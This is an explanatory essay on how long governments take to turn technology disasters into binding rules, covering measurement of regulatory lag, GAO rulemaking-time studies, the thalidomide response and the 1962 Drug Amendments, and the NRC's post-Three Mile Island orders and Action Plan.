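# Time from disaster to binding regulation in past technology crises

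## What counts as the lag between a disaster and a rule

Regulatory lag is the time between a harm and the binding rules a government adopts in response. The best-documented responses in American law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960; the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979; the gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984; the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989; the financial crisis of 2008; and the crashes of Colgan Air 3407 in 2009 and of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. The AI incidents of 2026 raise the same two questions of how long a government needs to turn a disaster into an enforceable rule and how long it is before the last company complies.

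A single disaster can have several lags, depending on which legal step ends the count. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process* uses the example of the lethal chemical releases at Bhopal and in West Virginia. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which required certain facilities to report how much of various toxic chemicals they released. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then wrote the detailed regulations and later added more than 300 substances to those in the law. The lag from Bhopal to the statute was about two years, but it is longer if measured to the EPA's regulations or to the day a plant first had to report one of the added substances.

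"Lag" usually refers to one of four intervals. Each starts on the trigger date, which may be the day of the harm or the day the public learned of it.

- The lag to first order ends with the first legally binding instruction to a company or industry.
- The lag to enactment ends when the president signs a statute.
- The lag to final rule ends when an agency publishes a regulation with legal force.
- The lag to full compliance ends on the last date on which anyone covered may still operate under the old standard.

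```
 Trigger    First      Statute     Final rule    Last day of
 date       order      signed      published     old standard
 |----------|----------|-----------|-------------|
 |<-------->|  lag to first order
 |<------------------->|  lag to enactment
 |<------------------------------->|  lag to final rule
 |<--------------------------------------------->|  lag to full compliance
```

The spacing is arbitrary and the order can vary. An agency that already has the necessary power can publish a rule without waiting for a statute, so in that case there is no lag to enactment. The final interval is often the longest because legislators and agencies tend to phase in a new duty, making it binding in stages, or to grandfather (exempt) products, plants or vehicles that existed before the rule. If the exemption is permanent, full compliance in this strict sense never occurs.

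### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed harm or near miss that moves a problem onto the government's agenda. John Kingdon made the term familiar in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, where he argued that such events can open a "policy window", a limited period in which officials will adopt measures they would otherwise have ignored. Thomas Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* suggests that this period is short after natural disasters. Officials and residents turn first to relief and rebuilding, then interest in preventing the next disaster fades, and technical experts are left trying to keep the subject alive. Measures that pass quickly tend to adjust existing policy. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress passed a law the same year, and one of its main effects was to raise funding for preventive work under an existing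 program from 10 to 15 percent of federal relief per disaster. The choice of lag matters because Congress can pass a statute while attention is high and leave the difficult part to an agency, whose work then continues for years after the public has moved on.

### Statutes, rules and orders

A statute, or act of Congress, can bind companies directly from whatever date Congress writes into it. Often, though, it instructs an agency, and companies have little new to obey until that agency acts. These instructions vary widely in detail. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress fixed certain pension insurance premiums to the dollar but told the Secretary of Agriculture little more than that the marketing of crops should be "orderly". Even a signed statute may never be carried out. Birkland lists a federal flood insurance act of 1956 whose program never started because the House refused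 to fund it.

A rule, or regulation, is law that an agency writes under power delegated by Congress. The agency usually publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments, commonly for at least 30 days. It considers the comments, revises the text and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. For significant rules, most agencies must also send the draft to the White House budget office for review before publication. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 law that governs this procedure, requires at least 30 days between publication and the date a rule takes effect, with some exceptions. The minimum is 60 days for rules that the law classes as major, according to *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), an audit by GAO, Congress's audit office. The agency can enforce the rule from its effective date, or from later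 compliance dates if it sets them. It can skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Courts can also set aside any rule they find arbitrary.

The National Archives' text of the same act defines an order as an agency's final disposition in a matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. An order is usually addressed to named parties, and may revoke a company's license, require it to stop a practice, or impose a penalty. There is no general round of public comment, and the order binds from the date it carries, subject to any appeal. An agency can also enforce a duty already in statute against a single company. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, cited a major retailer after holiday crowds crushed one of its workers to death. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) explains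 that OSHA relied on the general legal duty to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards, and needed no new rule about crowds. Such enforcement is fast but narrow, since a citation of one retailer does not bind others. A stopgap order is a fast binding measure, usually temporary or narrow, that an agency issues under powers it already holds. The legal forms of those powers differ from one agency to another.

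### How long rules take without a disaster

A five-year lag after a catastrophe may be quick for the agency concerned, even if it sounds like negligence. GAO has measured how long ordinary rulemaking takes several times, including in its audits of OSHA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Federal Rulemaking* (GAO, 2009) examined 16 randomly selected major or otherwise significant rules from the Department of Transportation, the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

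| Study | Sample | Typical time to final rule | Range | Start of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2012 | 58 significant OSHA standards completed 1981–2010 | Mean 7 years 9 months | 15 months to about 19 years | First public notice, or first entry on OSHA's regulatory agenda |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 rules from four agencies, completed January 2006 to May 2008 | Mean just over 4 years | About 1 year to nearly 14 | The agency's own estimate of when it began |
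| GAO, 2001 | 29 significant FAA rules completed in fiscal years 1995–2000 | Median about 2½ years | Under 1 year to almost 15 | Formal initiation, as FAA recorded it |

These figures are not directly comparable because a few very slow rules raise a mean much more than a median. In the 2009 sample, two FDA rules took more than ten years each. The mean is just over four years, while the median, calculated from GAO's figures for the separate phases, is a little under three and a half. GAO cautioned that the 16 rules do not represent all agencies, but the differences between the agencies sampled are large: the SEC's four rules averaged just over one year, the Department of Transportation's just over three, the EPA's five and a half and the FDA's seven.

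OSHA takes longer still, partly because courts require it to show that a standard is technologically and economically feasible, industry by industry. To do this, its staff and contractors visit worksites, generally only where the employer lets them in. If they want to survey an industry, designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. The fastest of the 58 standards, an update of permissible exposure limits for chemicals, took about 15 months, and a court later threw out all of it. Measuring the lag up to publication is convenient, but a published rule may not last.

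A statutory deadline, a date by which the legislature requires an agency to issue a rule, appears to speed up rulemaking. GAO found that the nine OSHA standards with time frames set by Congress or the courts took about 55 months on average, which implies that the other 49 averaged about 100 months. Some of that gap probably has another cause, because Congress also exempted OSHA from certain procedural steps for at least three of the nine. The evidence from aviation is weaker. Congress set time frames for seven of the FAA rulemakings, and the agency met two of them, both of which required it only to start by a certain date.

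All three counts leave out something more important to anyone measuring from a disaster, the time before the agency starts work. This wait can be long, and the median of two and a half years doesn't include it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, which FAA can decline. FAA took at least five years to open a rulemaking on a third of the 12 NTSB recommendations that GAO traced, and on a quarter of 20 mandates from Congress. On child safety seats, it took more than seven years. FAA had concluded that requiring the seats would push families onto other forms of transport and might increase total deaths, so the wait reflected disagreement as much as delay. By contrast, FAA acted within a month on a 1999 recommendation about flight data recorders on the Boeing 737.

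Broader samples give shorter times, including those from two groups with roughly opposite sympathies: Public Citizen, which advocates faster protections, and the Cato Institute, a think tank. Public Citizen's 2016 release, *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, used more than two decades of federal data and put the average for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, rising to 3.8 years for those completed in 2016. Cato's *What Regulatory Ossification* reported a median of 13 months, lowered in part by a few "instantaneous rulemakings." It too found OSHA far slower than other agencies. For a rule that follows a disaster, the usual pace of the agency writing it is therefore a better benchmark than a government-wide average.

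### Three problems of measurement

The choice of trigger date can change the measured lag more than anything the government does. Birkland describes the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act of 1977 as a response to concerns raised by several events, including the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. The lag to enactment is thirteen years if counted from Alaska and six if counted from San Fernando. The longer figure is better if the Alaska earthquake put the problem on the agenda, and the shorter one is better if Congress would not have acted without a second earthquake close to Los Angeles. The same difficulty arises with harms that stay hidden for years, because the lag can be counted from the injury or from the public's discovery of it.

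Bills already pending when the event happened have the opposite effect, making the government's response look faster than it was. The drug law that Congress passed in 1962 after thalidomide grew out of a bill already before the Senate. Suppose legislators spend three years on a bill, an accident happens, and the president signs it four months later. The lag to enactment is four months, but a government starting from nothing could not have matched it. Agencies also do preparatory work. In its 2009 study, GAO noted that staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before a rulemaking formally began, and that a fuel economy rule for light trucks drew on decades of earlier work at the same agency. A short lag may therefore leave out years of preparation, which makes it a weak guide to how fast a government would act on a problem it had not prepared for.

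Lists of regulatory lags include only crises that ended in rules, and this omission is the hardest problem to correct. In 2012, testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, described a case that such lists would leave out. Federal chemical accident investigators had recommended that OSHA write a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery near Savannah, Georgia, killing 14 workers, and three years after that, a series of iron dust explosions killed five more. Nearly six years after the recommendation, OSHA still had not issued a rule, so the lag had no end date and could not be included in an average.

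Ordinary rulemaking data have the same gap. FAA's median comes from the 29 completed rules among the 76 in GAO's database. Of the other 47, FAA had proposed 22 without finishing them, begun 11 without yet proposing anything, withdrawn five after proposing them, and dropped nine before proposing them. Some of the unfinished rules would eventually have added long durations, while the 14 that FAA gave up have no duration to include. The disasters from thalidomide to the 737 MAX are also a selected sample, since all of them led to binding requirements of some sort. Their lags can show how long a government took when it did act, but not how often a comparable disaster produces no rule.

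## Thalidomide and the Drug Amendments of 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal brought thalidomide to market in the late 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects, often shortened or missing arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies. Although the FDA had not approved the drug for sale, Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962, also called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments after their sponsors. President Kennedy signed the law less than three months after the scandal broke in the American press, but the FDA has still not finished applying one part of it to drugs that were already on sale when it passed.

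### From price hearings to a drug safety law

The law began as an attempt to deal with drug prices. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, chair of the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, opened hearings on the drug industry. According to FDA's 2012 anniversary history, *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them. He introduced a bill to enforce honest labeling and marketing.

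In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer new to the agency. Kelsey recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that a letter in a British medical journal alerted her early in 1961 to nerve damage in long-term users. She and her colleagues then asked what the drug might do to a fetus over nine months. Merrell had studied it only in late pregnancy, and offered a warning label instead of a new study. Kelsey had still not approved the application when reports of birth defects arrived from Germany.

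Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, told Grünenthal on November 15, 1961 that he suspected thalidomide of causing the deformities, and the company withdrew the drug that month. Merrell informed the FDA on November 30 and withdrew its application on March 8, 1962. In April, Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins who had spent about six weeks investigating in Germany, showed Kelsey her photographs and case histories. She then warned the American College of Physicians and also testified to the House committee considering changes to the drug laws.

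None of this was enough to move Kefauver's bill. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, writes that Kefauver alerted the press in July because, he later claimed, the bill was losing momentum. Morton Mintz's story in the Washington Post, usually dated July 15, got the bill moving. Kelsey remembers that five or six years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away". In the usual chronology, the Senate passed its version on August 23 and the House its own on September 27. The FDA says both houses passed the bill unanimously on October 2, perhaps meaning the agreed text. Kennedy signed the law on October 10.

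| Possible trigger date | Event | Lag to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1959 | Kefauver's hearings open | Nearly 3 years |
| November 30, 1961 | The FDA learns of the German withdrawal | 314 days |
| April 11, 1962 | Taussig warns American physicians | 182 days |
| July 15, 1962 | The Washington Post story | 87 days |

November 30, 1961 is the fairest starting date, and it gives a lag of a little over ten months to enactment. By then the federal government knew that a drug under its review had probably caused a disaster abroad. The newspaper story came more than seven months later, and the bill's sponsor had helped bring about the publicity, so the 87 days measure how quickly Congress acts once the public is angry. Counting from the 1959 hearings makes even less sense, because they were about prices and nobody had yet connected thalidomide with birth defects.

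A government's response time includes its period of uncertainty after a warning, so a count that starts only when the evidence is conclusive omits part of it. There is still a reasonable case for starting the count in April. Kelsey recalls that little evidence on the deformities had been published until about February 1962, and that the FDA thought Merrell had its American trials under control.

### What the law changed

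Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. It could start selling the drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days, so Kelsey had to raise her objections to thalidomide within that time.

Section 104 of the *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default by barring companies from shipping a new drug across state lines until the government had approved it. The FDA had 180 days, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stayed off the market if the agency missed that deadline.

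Section 102 added an effectiveness requirement. A company now needed "substantial evidence" that its drug would do what the label claimed. The statute defined this evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations, by qualified experts. The FDA had to refuse an application without such evidence and withdraw an earlier approval if the evidence turned out to be lacking. Other sections required good manufacturing practice, gave the FDA control of prescription drug advertising, and required inspections of drug factories at least every two years.

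Opponents argued that the amendments would hold back new medicines. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single-drug products fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the law caused.

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and the disaster had little to do with its effectiveness. The drug reached Americans through clinical trials. While Merrell's application was pending, the company distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including at least 207 pregnant women. The FDA linked 17 American births to the drug. Kelsey attributes about ten of them to tablets from the trials and the rest to thalidomide that families had obtained overseas. She adds that nobody knows how many miscarriages and stillbirths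 went uncounted.

The FDA did not know how widely the drug had spread. Merrell's first list of investigators had named 30 or 40 doctors, and the agency did not receive the full list of more than a thousand until late April 1962, five months after the German withdrawal. The company had told many of the doctors left off the first list to expect the drug on sale soon and not to worry about record-keeping. It had no duty to tell the FDA about any of these trials, because regulations at the time required neither notice before a trial of a new drug nor reports afterward (Associated Press, in The Michigan Daily, 1963).

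### The FDA's rules for drug trials

The FDA already had the power to close much of this gap. Time's *Medicine* column reported that while the bill was on its way to the White House, the agency drew up tighter rules for drug testing under the old law. A physician who wanted to try an unapproved drug on patients would have to register with the FDA, submit evidence of his qualifications and keep full records. Medical researchers were worried, and the Harvard Crimson editorial *Testing Drugs* (October 29, 1962) praised the agency for promising the National Institute of Health that the rules would not hinder qualified researchers. By then Kennedy had signed the bill, and the FDA was still revising its draft rules.

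The FDA announced the final version of its drug-testing rules on January 5, 1963, and published them three days later. They were to take effect on February 7. The rules required a company to do adequate animal studies before testing a drug in people, notify the FDA, and give it full details of where the drug was being sent. The agency could stop a trial if the drug appeared unsafe or ineffective.

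The Michigan Daily report listed the FDA's concessions to its critics. Investigators could keep most patients' names out of inspections and had to keep only necessary records. Scientists could report their findings as long as the sponsor did not use them for promotion. A doctor who needed an experimental drug to save a life could join a trial by telephone. A spokesman for the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, acknowledged that the agency had tried to meet the basic objections but called the remaining paperwork "enormous".

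When these rules began to bind companies in February 1963, they seem to have still rested at least partly on the 1938 act, as Time had reported of the draft. Section 103 of the Drug Amendments, which expanded the FDA's authority over trials, did not take effect until May 1963. In a 1978 notice, however, the FDA described many of its research regulations as having been issued in 1963 under the Amendments. The agency could probably have written much of what the rules contained before thalidomide reached any American patient.

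### When each part took effect

Section 107 of the statute set several effective dates for the main drug provisions, and other sections set their own. Some provisions took effect on signature, and others on "the first day of the seventh calendar month" after the month of enactment, which was May 1, 1963. Secondary accounts often give a single effective date for the whole law. Tantibanchachai, for instance, gives February 7, 1963, which is the date of the trial rules.

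| Date | What became binding |
|---|---|
| October 10, 1962 | Government approval before sale, proof of effectiveness for new drugs, broader factory inspections |
| February 7, 1963 | The FDA's rules for drug trials |
| May 1, 1963 | Good manufacturing practice, records and reports on approved drugs, certification of all antibiotics, new labeling requirements |
| June 20, 1963 | The FDA's detailed rules on manufacturing, new drug applications and advertising |
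| October 10, 1964 | Withdrawal of previously approved drugs for lack of evidence that they work |

The new requirements for drug advertising followed a slightly different schedule, applying to products already on sale from May 1 or from the date of the FDA's first advertising regulations, whichever came earlier.

A company could therefore have a duty before it knew exactly what the duty required. Manufacturers had to follow "current good manufacturing practice" from May 1, but the FDA did not publish its criteria for buildings, equipment, staff and laboratory tests in the Federal Register (1963) until June 20, the day they took effect. The agency had proposed the rules in February and took about four months to consider extensive comments and finish the text. It issued the final rules a little over eight months after the law was signed. By comparison, the FDA rules in GAO's 2009 sample took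 an average of seven years. Congress had done some of the drafting in 1962, and the FDA's new application form repeated the statutory definition of substantial evidence almost word for word. The lag to final rule, counted from November 30, 1961, was nearly 19 months.

### The drugs already on the market

The effectiveness requirement would have immediately made illegal many drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Congress therefore deemed the existing approvals valid and gave manufacturers two years to gather evidence of effectiveness, after which the FDA could begin removing drugs that lacked it. *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, the FDA's current page on the resulting review, puts the number of affected drugs at more than 3,400.

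The two years produced very little. *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, gives the most detailed account of what followed. In 1964 the FDA ordered manufacturers to report whether they were still marketing their drugs as approved, and to send data supporting any promotional claims beyond the approved label. The industry did not comply, and its trade association challenged the regulation in a lawsuit that was still pending six years later.

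The review began under a new commissioner, James Goddard. In July 1966 he contracted with the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to have expert panels judge the evidence. The FDA told manufacturers to send in their best evidence within 60 days, then extended the deadline several times, finally to July 1967. The panels delivered 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969, covering roughly 3,700 drugs by the court's count.

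The FDA then evaluated each report itself before publishing it. A manufacturer whose drug it rated "probably effective" had another 12 months to find better evidence, one whose drug was "possibly effective" had six, and one whose drug lacked substantial evidence had 30 days. The drugs could all stay on sale in the meantime. By late 1970 the agency had published fewer than half of the reports. Its commissioner expected to publish the rest by July 1971, but in February 1972 the FDA told the court that it had still not evaluated 814 of them. It also planned to leave 260 reports on over-the-counter drugs unrated and to start a separate program for those products. The panels had found only about a quarter of them effective.

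The American Public Health Association sued to end the delay, and won. The FDA argued that its published ratings were not formal findings, so it remained free to choose when to begin withdrawing a drug. Judge Bryant rejected this because the statute said that the government "shall" withdraw approval when substantial evidence is lacking. He found that the agency had also left drugs on the market after their manufacturers missed the deadline for requesting a hearing. He accepted that manufacturers needed time to do studies, but said that Congress had already allowed for that with the two-year grace period, which the FDA had no authority to extend. He ordered the agency to release the remaining reports and concluded that the court should set a deadline for the whole review.

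The delay mattered to patients, since the FDA later reported that the review had found nearly 40 percent of the products ineffective.

Manufacturers also tried to escape the review altogether. Section 107(c)(4), the law's grandfather clause, permanently exempted a drug from the effectiveness requirement if, on the day before enactment, it was on sale, was not a "new drug" under the 1938 act, and was not covered by an effective application. The company had to keep to the uses on the existing label to retain the exemption. The number of drugs it protected was disputed. Chemical Week's *Washington Newsletter* (1963) described drugs marketed before the amendments as "generally covered", and reported that the industry expected to go to court to keep their advertising outside the FDA's control too.

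The dispute over the exemption reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973). USV sold capsules, syrups and tablets containing an extract of fruit skins, which it recommended for ailments from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. The Academy's panels had found no proof that the products worked. Seven had gone through the FDA's application process in the 1950s, but USV argued that it had since withdrawn those applications and so qualified for the exemption. Two others had never had their own applications.

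The Court ruled against the company on all nine. Congress had meant to exempt only drugs that had never been subject to the new-drug process, so a company could not gain the exemption by withdrawing its application. The same applied to "me-too" drugs, copies of an approved product sold without their own application. Otherwise, a company would have had to prove that the original drug was effective while copies stayed on sale without that proof. The decision kept most prescription drugs subject to the law, but it also confirmed that the FDA had a large task, since the copies outnumbered the approved originals.

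The work is still unfinished. On May 27, 2026, the FDA issued its latest final decision, in a case about hormone tablets that it had opened in the 1970s. It lists five proceedings as still open, including one on amphetamines and one on extended-release nitroglycerin, and its policy is to let the drugs stay on the market until it decides. The lag to full compliance is therefore almost 65 years and growing, and any drug that does qualify under the grandfather clause will never have to comply.

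### Does the case show that Congress can act in months?

Congress moved quickly in the summer of 1962 partly because it already had a bill, which it revised before passing. The FDA says that Kefauver reintroduced his bill with provisions the agency had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a requirement for patient consent at the last minute. Kelsey links this requirement to the FDA's visits to the doctors on Merrell's list, which had shown that many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug.

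Congress settled the consent requirement in a few weeks. Some reformers wanted doctors to inform every patient. Time magazine objected that this would make it impossible to run double-blind studies, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is getting the drug and who a placebo. Congress allowed doctors to skip consent where they considered it "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's interests, and an industry spokesman said that drug companies could accept this. The exception was broad enough that a doctor handing out thalidomide might have used it.

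Time also judged that nothing in the new law could guarantee against a second thalidomide disaster. That is partly fair, since no test of effectiveness would have revealed the danger to a fetus, but it undervalues the end of automatic approval. Taussig was convinced that the old system would ordinarily have let thalidomide through, and a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey could have let it through just by missing a deadline.

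The case is weak support for the claim because Congress spent the 87 days finishing and extending a bill it had been fighting over for years. The FDA already had powers over drug trials and was drafting rules before Kennedy signed the bill, but its rules did not bind anyone until four months after he signed, so waiting for Congress was not the main reason the gap in regulating trials lasted so long.

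## Three Mile Island and the NRC action plan

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, could respond to Three Mile Island without a new statute because it already had the power to order a license holder to change its plant or shut it down. It began ordering shutdowns within six weeks of the accident. It then took more than two years to start turning its longer list of safety improvements into orders, and some of that work lasted a decade.

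### The accident and the first hundred days

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat, and a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it had closed. Believing the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and official studies found no detectable harm to the health of people nearby.

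The NRC sent its first bulletin on April 1 to plants with reactors designed by Babcock & Wilcox, which had also designed the damaged one. In a bulletin, the agency describes a problem, asks licensees to take certain steps and requires a written reply. The steps are not binding, but a company that refuses to take them risks an order. On April 12 The Harvard Crimson reported that the NRC might extend its instructions to another 34 pressurized water reactors, the general type used at Three Mile Island. A spokesman said the agency was not considering shutting down any plants.

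That position lasted less than four weeks. The commissioners met several times in the last week of April. At one meeting, the Union of Concerned Scientists (1979), an advocacy group, urged them to close every Babcock & Wilcox plant until someone could explain the accident. Between May 7 and May 17, the NRC ordered utilities to shut the plants, or keep them shut, until they had made immediate changes to help the plants withstand sudden disturbances such as a loss of feedwater. The group thought this response too weak and petitioned for the immediate shutdown of two of Duke Power's three Oconee units in South Carolina, which suggests that the order to Duke had not closed all three at once.

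Utilities worried instead about losing generating capacity. Time's *Nixing Nukes* noted that a large loss just before summer, when demand for electricity soars, could cause trouble, and the president of Mississippi Power & Light made the same complaint in a telegram that reached Senator Thad Cochran. In its reply to Cochran (1979), the NRC said the orders had affected seven operating units. It allowed Arkansas Unit 1 to restart on June 14 and cleared the last of the seven on July 6, before the usual summer peak.

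The lag to first order was therefore 40 days, and the last of these shutdown orders was lifted 100 days after the accident. Much of that speed came from the orders' narrow scope. NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on July 18, 1979* (1979) lists only eight sister units, belonging to six companies, and seven of them could reopen once the NRC's director of reactor regulation approved a short list of changes. The companies also had to make longer-term modifications "as promptly as practicable", with no fixed date. The NRC ordered the eighth unit, Three Mile Island's own undamaged reactor, to stay shut until after a public hearing, and it did not run again until October 1985.

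### The lessons report and the President's Commission

An NRC task force published its short-term lessons in July 1979. Its 23 recommendations included having a shift technical advisor on duty at every plant, someone with engineering training who could diagnose an accident. The NRC's outside safety advisers recommended adding three instruments to measure pressure, water level and hydrogen inside the containment building during an accident. The staff wrote to licensees that fall with instructions and dates, and left them some room to propose other ways of providing the advisor's functions.

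Neither the report nor the letters changed a plant's license. The staff handled that separately, after checking what each plant had done about the most urgent recommendations, which it called Category A. NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned (Generic Letter 80-61)* (1980), dated July 2, gave the owners of pressurized water reactors model technical specifications (the operating limits attached to a license) covering the changes. Once the NRC added the new specifications to a plant's license, ignoring them violated the license. For this group of improvements, the license amendments came after most of the physical work.

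President Carter had meanwhile appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 it called for fundamental changes in how the NRC and the industry were organized and how they thought about safety. The commission could only advise. For example, it recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter and Congress kept the five. Its influence depended on what the NRC did with its advice, and the agency was still reporting on this a decade later in *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989).

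### The Action Plan

By late 1979 the NRC had more recommendations than it could act on at once. It circulated a draft plan, NUREG-0660. In February 1980 a working group of the Atomic Industrial Forum (AIF), the nuclear industry's trade association, warned that many new items "of lesser value" would dilute the safety work already under way. The group also feared further delay to the licensing of new plants, which the NRC had interrupted after the accident. The group had an obvious interest in a shorter list, but the risk was real, since the same engineers would have to carry out both the important changes and the trivial ones.

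The NRC published the final plan, which had 176 items, in May 1980. The staff ranked the items mainly by how much each was likely to improve safety, while considering the time and resources each would need, and sorted them into priority groups. In a second volume, the NRC answered the trade association's comments point by point and compared the plan with Carter's response to the Kemeny report.

The plan divided responsibility by chapter. According to the NRC's *TMI Action Plan Items*, chapters I to IV set out work for the agency's staff or for licensees. Chapter V covered the NRC's own policy, organization and management. It originally listed 17 actions for the commissioners, which the staff later grouped into seven subjects. Many items required work from both the staff and utilities. The staff might have to write criteria for a new instrument before a utility could design it, so a delay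 at the NRC could hold up work at the plants.

A plan of this kind binds nobody outside the agency. The NRC could have turned its contents into regulations by publishing proposals and inviting public comment, but it mostly sent letters to licensees instead. Darrell Eisenhut, who directed the agency's licensing division, was preparing such letters in June. His *Implementation of TMI Action Plan Items* (Eisenhut, 1980) gives some of the reasoning for a group of requirements that already had proposed dates. His division considered none of them significant enough to need public comment beforehand, and the staff had already sent all but two to licensees on May 7.

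### Making the requirements binding

Eisenhut sent the industry a draft clarification of the requirements on September 5, 1980. The staff held four regional meetings to explain the draft and hear the industry's objections, then revised it. NRC's *Post TMI Requirements, NUREG-0737 (Generic Letter 80-90)* (1980), a letter dated October 31 and published as a report in November, brought together every item the commissioners had approved so far, with a schedule for each. The utilities had already seen most of the items in earlier letters, and Eisenhut marked the new ones with an asterisk. More items were to follow once the staff had worked out the details.

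Under the letter, a company applying for an operating license could not get one until it had completed every item due before licensing. A company that already had a license only had to reply within 45 days, either confirming that it would meet the dates or proposing others and justifying the delay. Eisenhut said the NRC would then take whatever action was needed to make these commitments enforceable, including issuing orders.

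The first large group of orders came more than eight months later. NRC's *Order Confirming Licensee Commitments on Post-TMI Related Issues* (1981), dated July 10, covered items due by June 30 that the Vermont Yankee plant had already promised in a series of letters to complete. Eisenhut found that public health and safety required these commitments and ordered the company to meet them within 30 days. Anyone affected could request a hearing, but a request would not suspend the order. The NRC sent a similar order to the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin the same day. The NRC's covering letter (1981) said the purpose was to encourage completion in line with the staff's recommended schedule.

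When the NRC issued the Vermont Yankee order, a little over 27 months after the accident, most of the recommended dates had passed. The order's attachment set January 1, 1981 as the due date for most entries, including a trained technical advisor on each shift. Many entries called only for a document, such as a design for new instruments or a report on relief valve failures. The NRC had let the company send some of this information late, reasoning that late paperwork would not delay changes to the plant. Utilities had been treating the October letter as binding, or at least making promises on that basis. But in the order, Eisenhut still called the letter's contents the staff's "proposed requirements".

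Items with later dates took longer still. The NRC's orders of March 1983 to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, covered items that the staff had wanted completed on or after July 1, 1981. The NRC had first asked the utility for its plans, and it attached the utility's own schedule to the orders. A company has little reason to challenge an order to do what it has already agreed to do, so this method probably saved the agency many hearings. It also gave the companies considerable influence over their deadlines.

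The NRC wrote a regulation when it needed to change every plant's duties at once. It proposed new emergency planning requirements in December 1979 and published the final rule on August 19, 1980, nearly 17 months after the accident. The rule took effect on November 3. It required plans to protect people within about ten miles of a plant from direct exposure, and to protect food and water within about fifty miles. Each utility also had to be able to alert people near its plant within about 15 minutes. The NRC added these duties to the conditions that its regulations attach to every reactor license, so they bound existing plants without the NRC having to amend each license.

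Even so, the NRC phased in the rule. Utilities were supposed to have sirens and other warning systems ready by July 1, 1981. Many were going to miss the deadline, and the NRC moved it to February 1, 1982.

| Date | Step | Time since the accident | Force on plants already licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 1979 | First bulletin | 4 days | Written reply required |
| May 7, 1979 | First orders to Babcock & Wilcox plants | 40 days | Binding |
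| July 1979 | Short-term lessons report | About 4 months | None by itself |
| October 1979 | President's Commission report | 7 months | None |
| May 1980 | Action Plan (NUREG-0660) | About 14 months | None by itself |
| August 19, 1980 | Emergency planning rule | Nearly 17 months | Binding from November 3, 1980 |
| October 31, 1980 | Clarified requirements (NUREG-0737) | 19 months | Written reply required |
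| July 10, 1981 | Orders on items due by June 30, 1981 | Just over 27 months | Binding |
| March 25, 1983 | Orders to the Tennessee Valley Authority on later items | Almost 4 years | Binding |

### What GAO found in 1985

The NRC had planned to finish quickly, with 102 of the 104 items that had completion dates due by January 1983. GAO (1985) published an audit of the plan two and a half years later. It sent questionnaires to the 65 plants that held licenses at the time of the accident, reported results from 51, and separately examined the NRC staff's progress.

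The utilities had completed 84 percent of their tasks and expected to finish the rest at the end of 1989. Even without further delays, full compliance would come ten years and nine months after the accident. These figures came from the companies and exclude 14 plants. If those plants were behind the others, 84 percent is too high.

The NRC's staff had done worse, completing only 55 percent of its 222 tasks. The tasks it finished late were 13 months late on average. That average excludes the roughly 100 tasks still open, so it understates the delay, as the FAA's figures for completed rules do. The staff probably lagged behind the utilities partly because many of its tasks were studies or new regulations that no order required, with no penalty for finishing late.

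GAO also found 37 top-priority tasks still open, although 70 lower-priority tasks were finished. Finishing minor tasks first can be reasonable, since they may take only a few weeks and there is little point in holding them back until major ones are done. But the figures partly support the trade association's fear in 1980 that a long list would draw effort away from the most important work.

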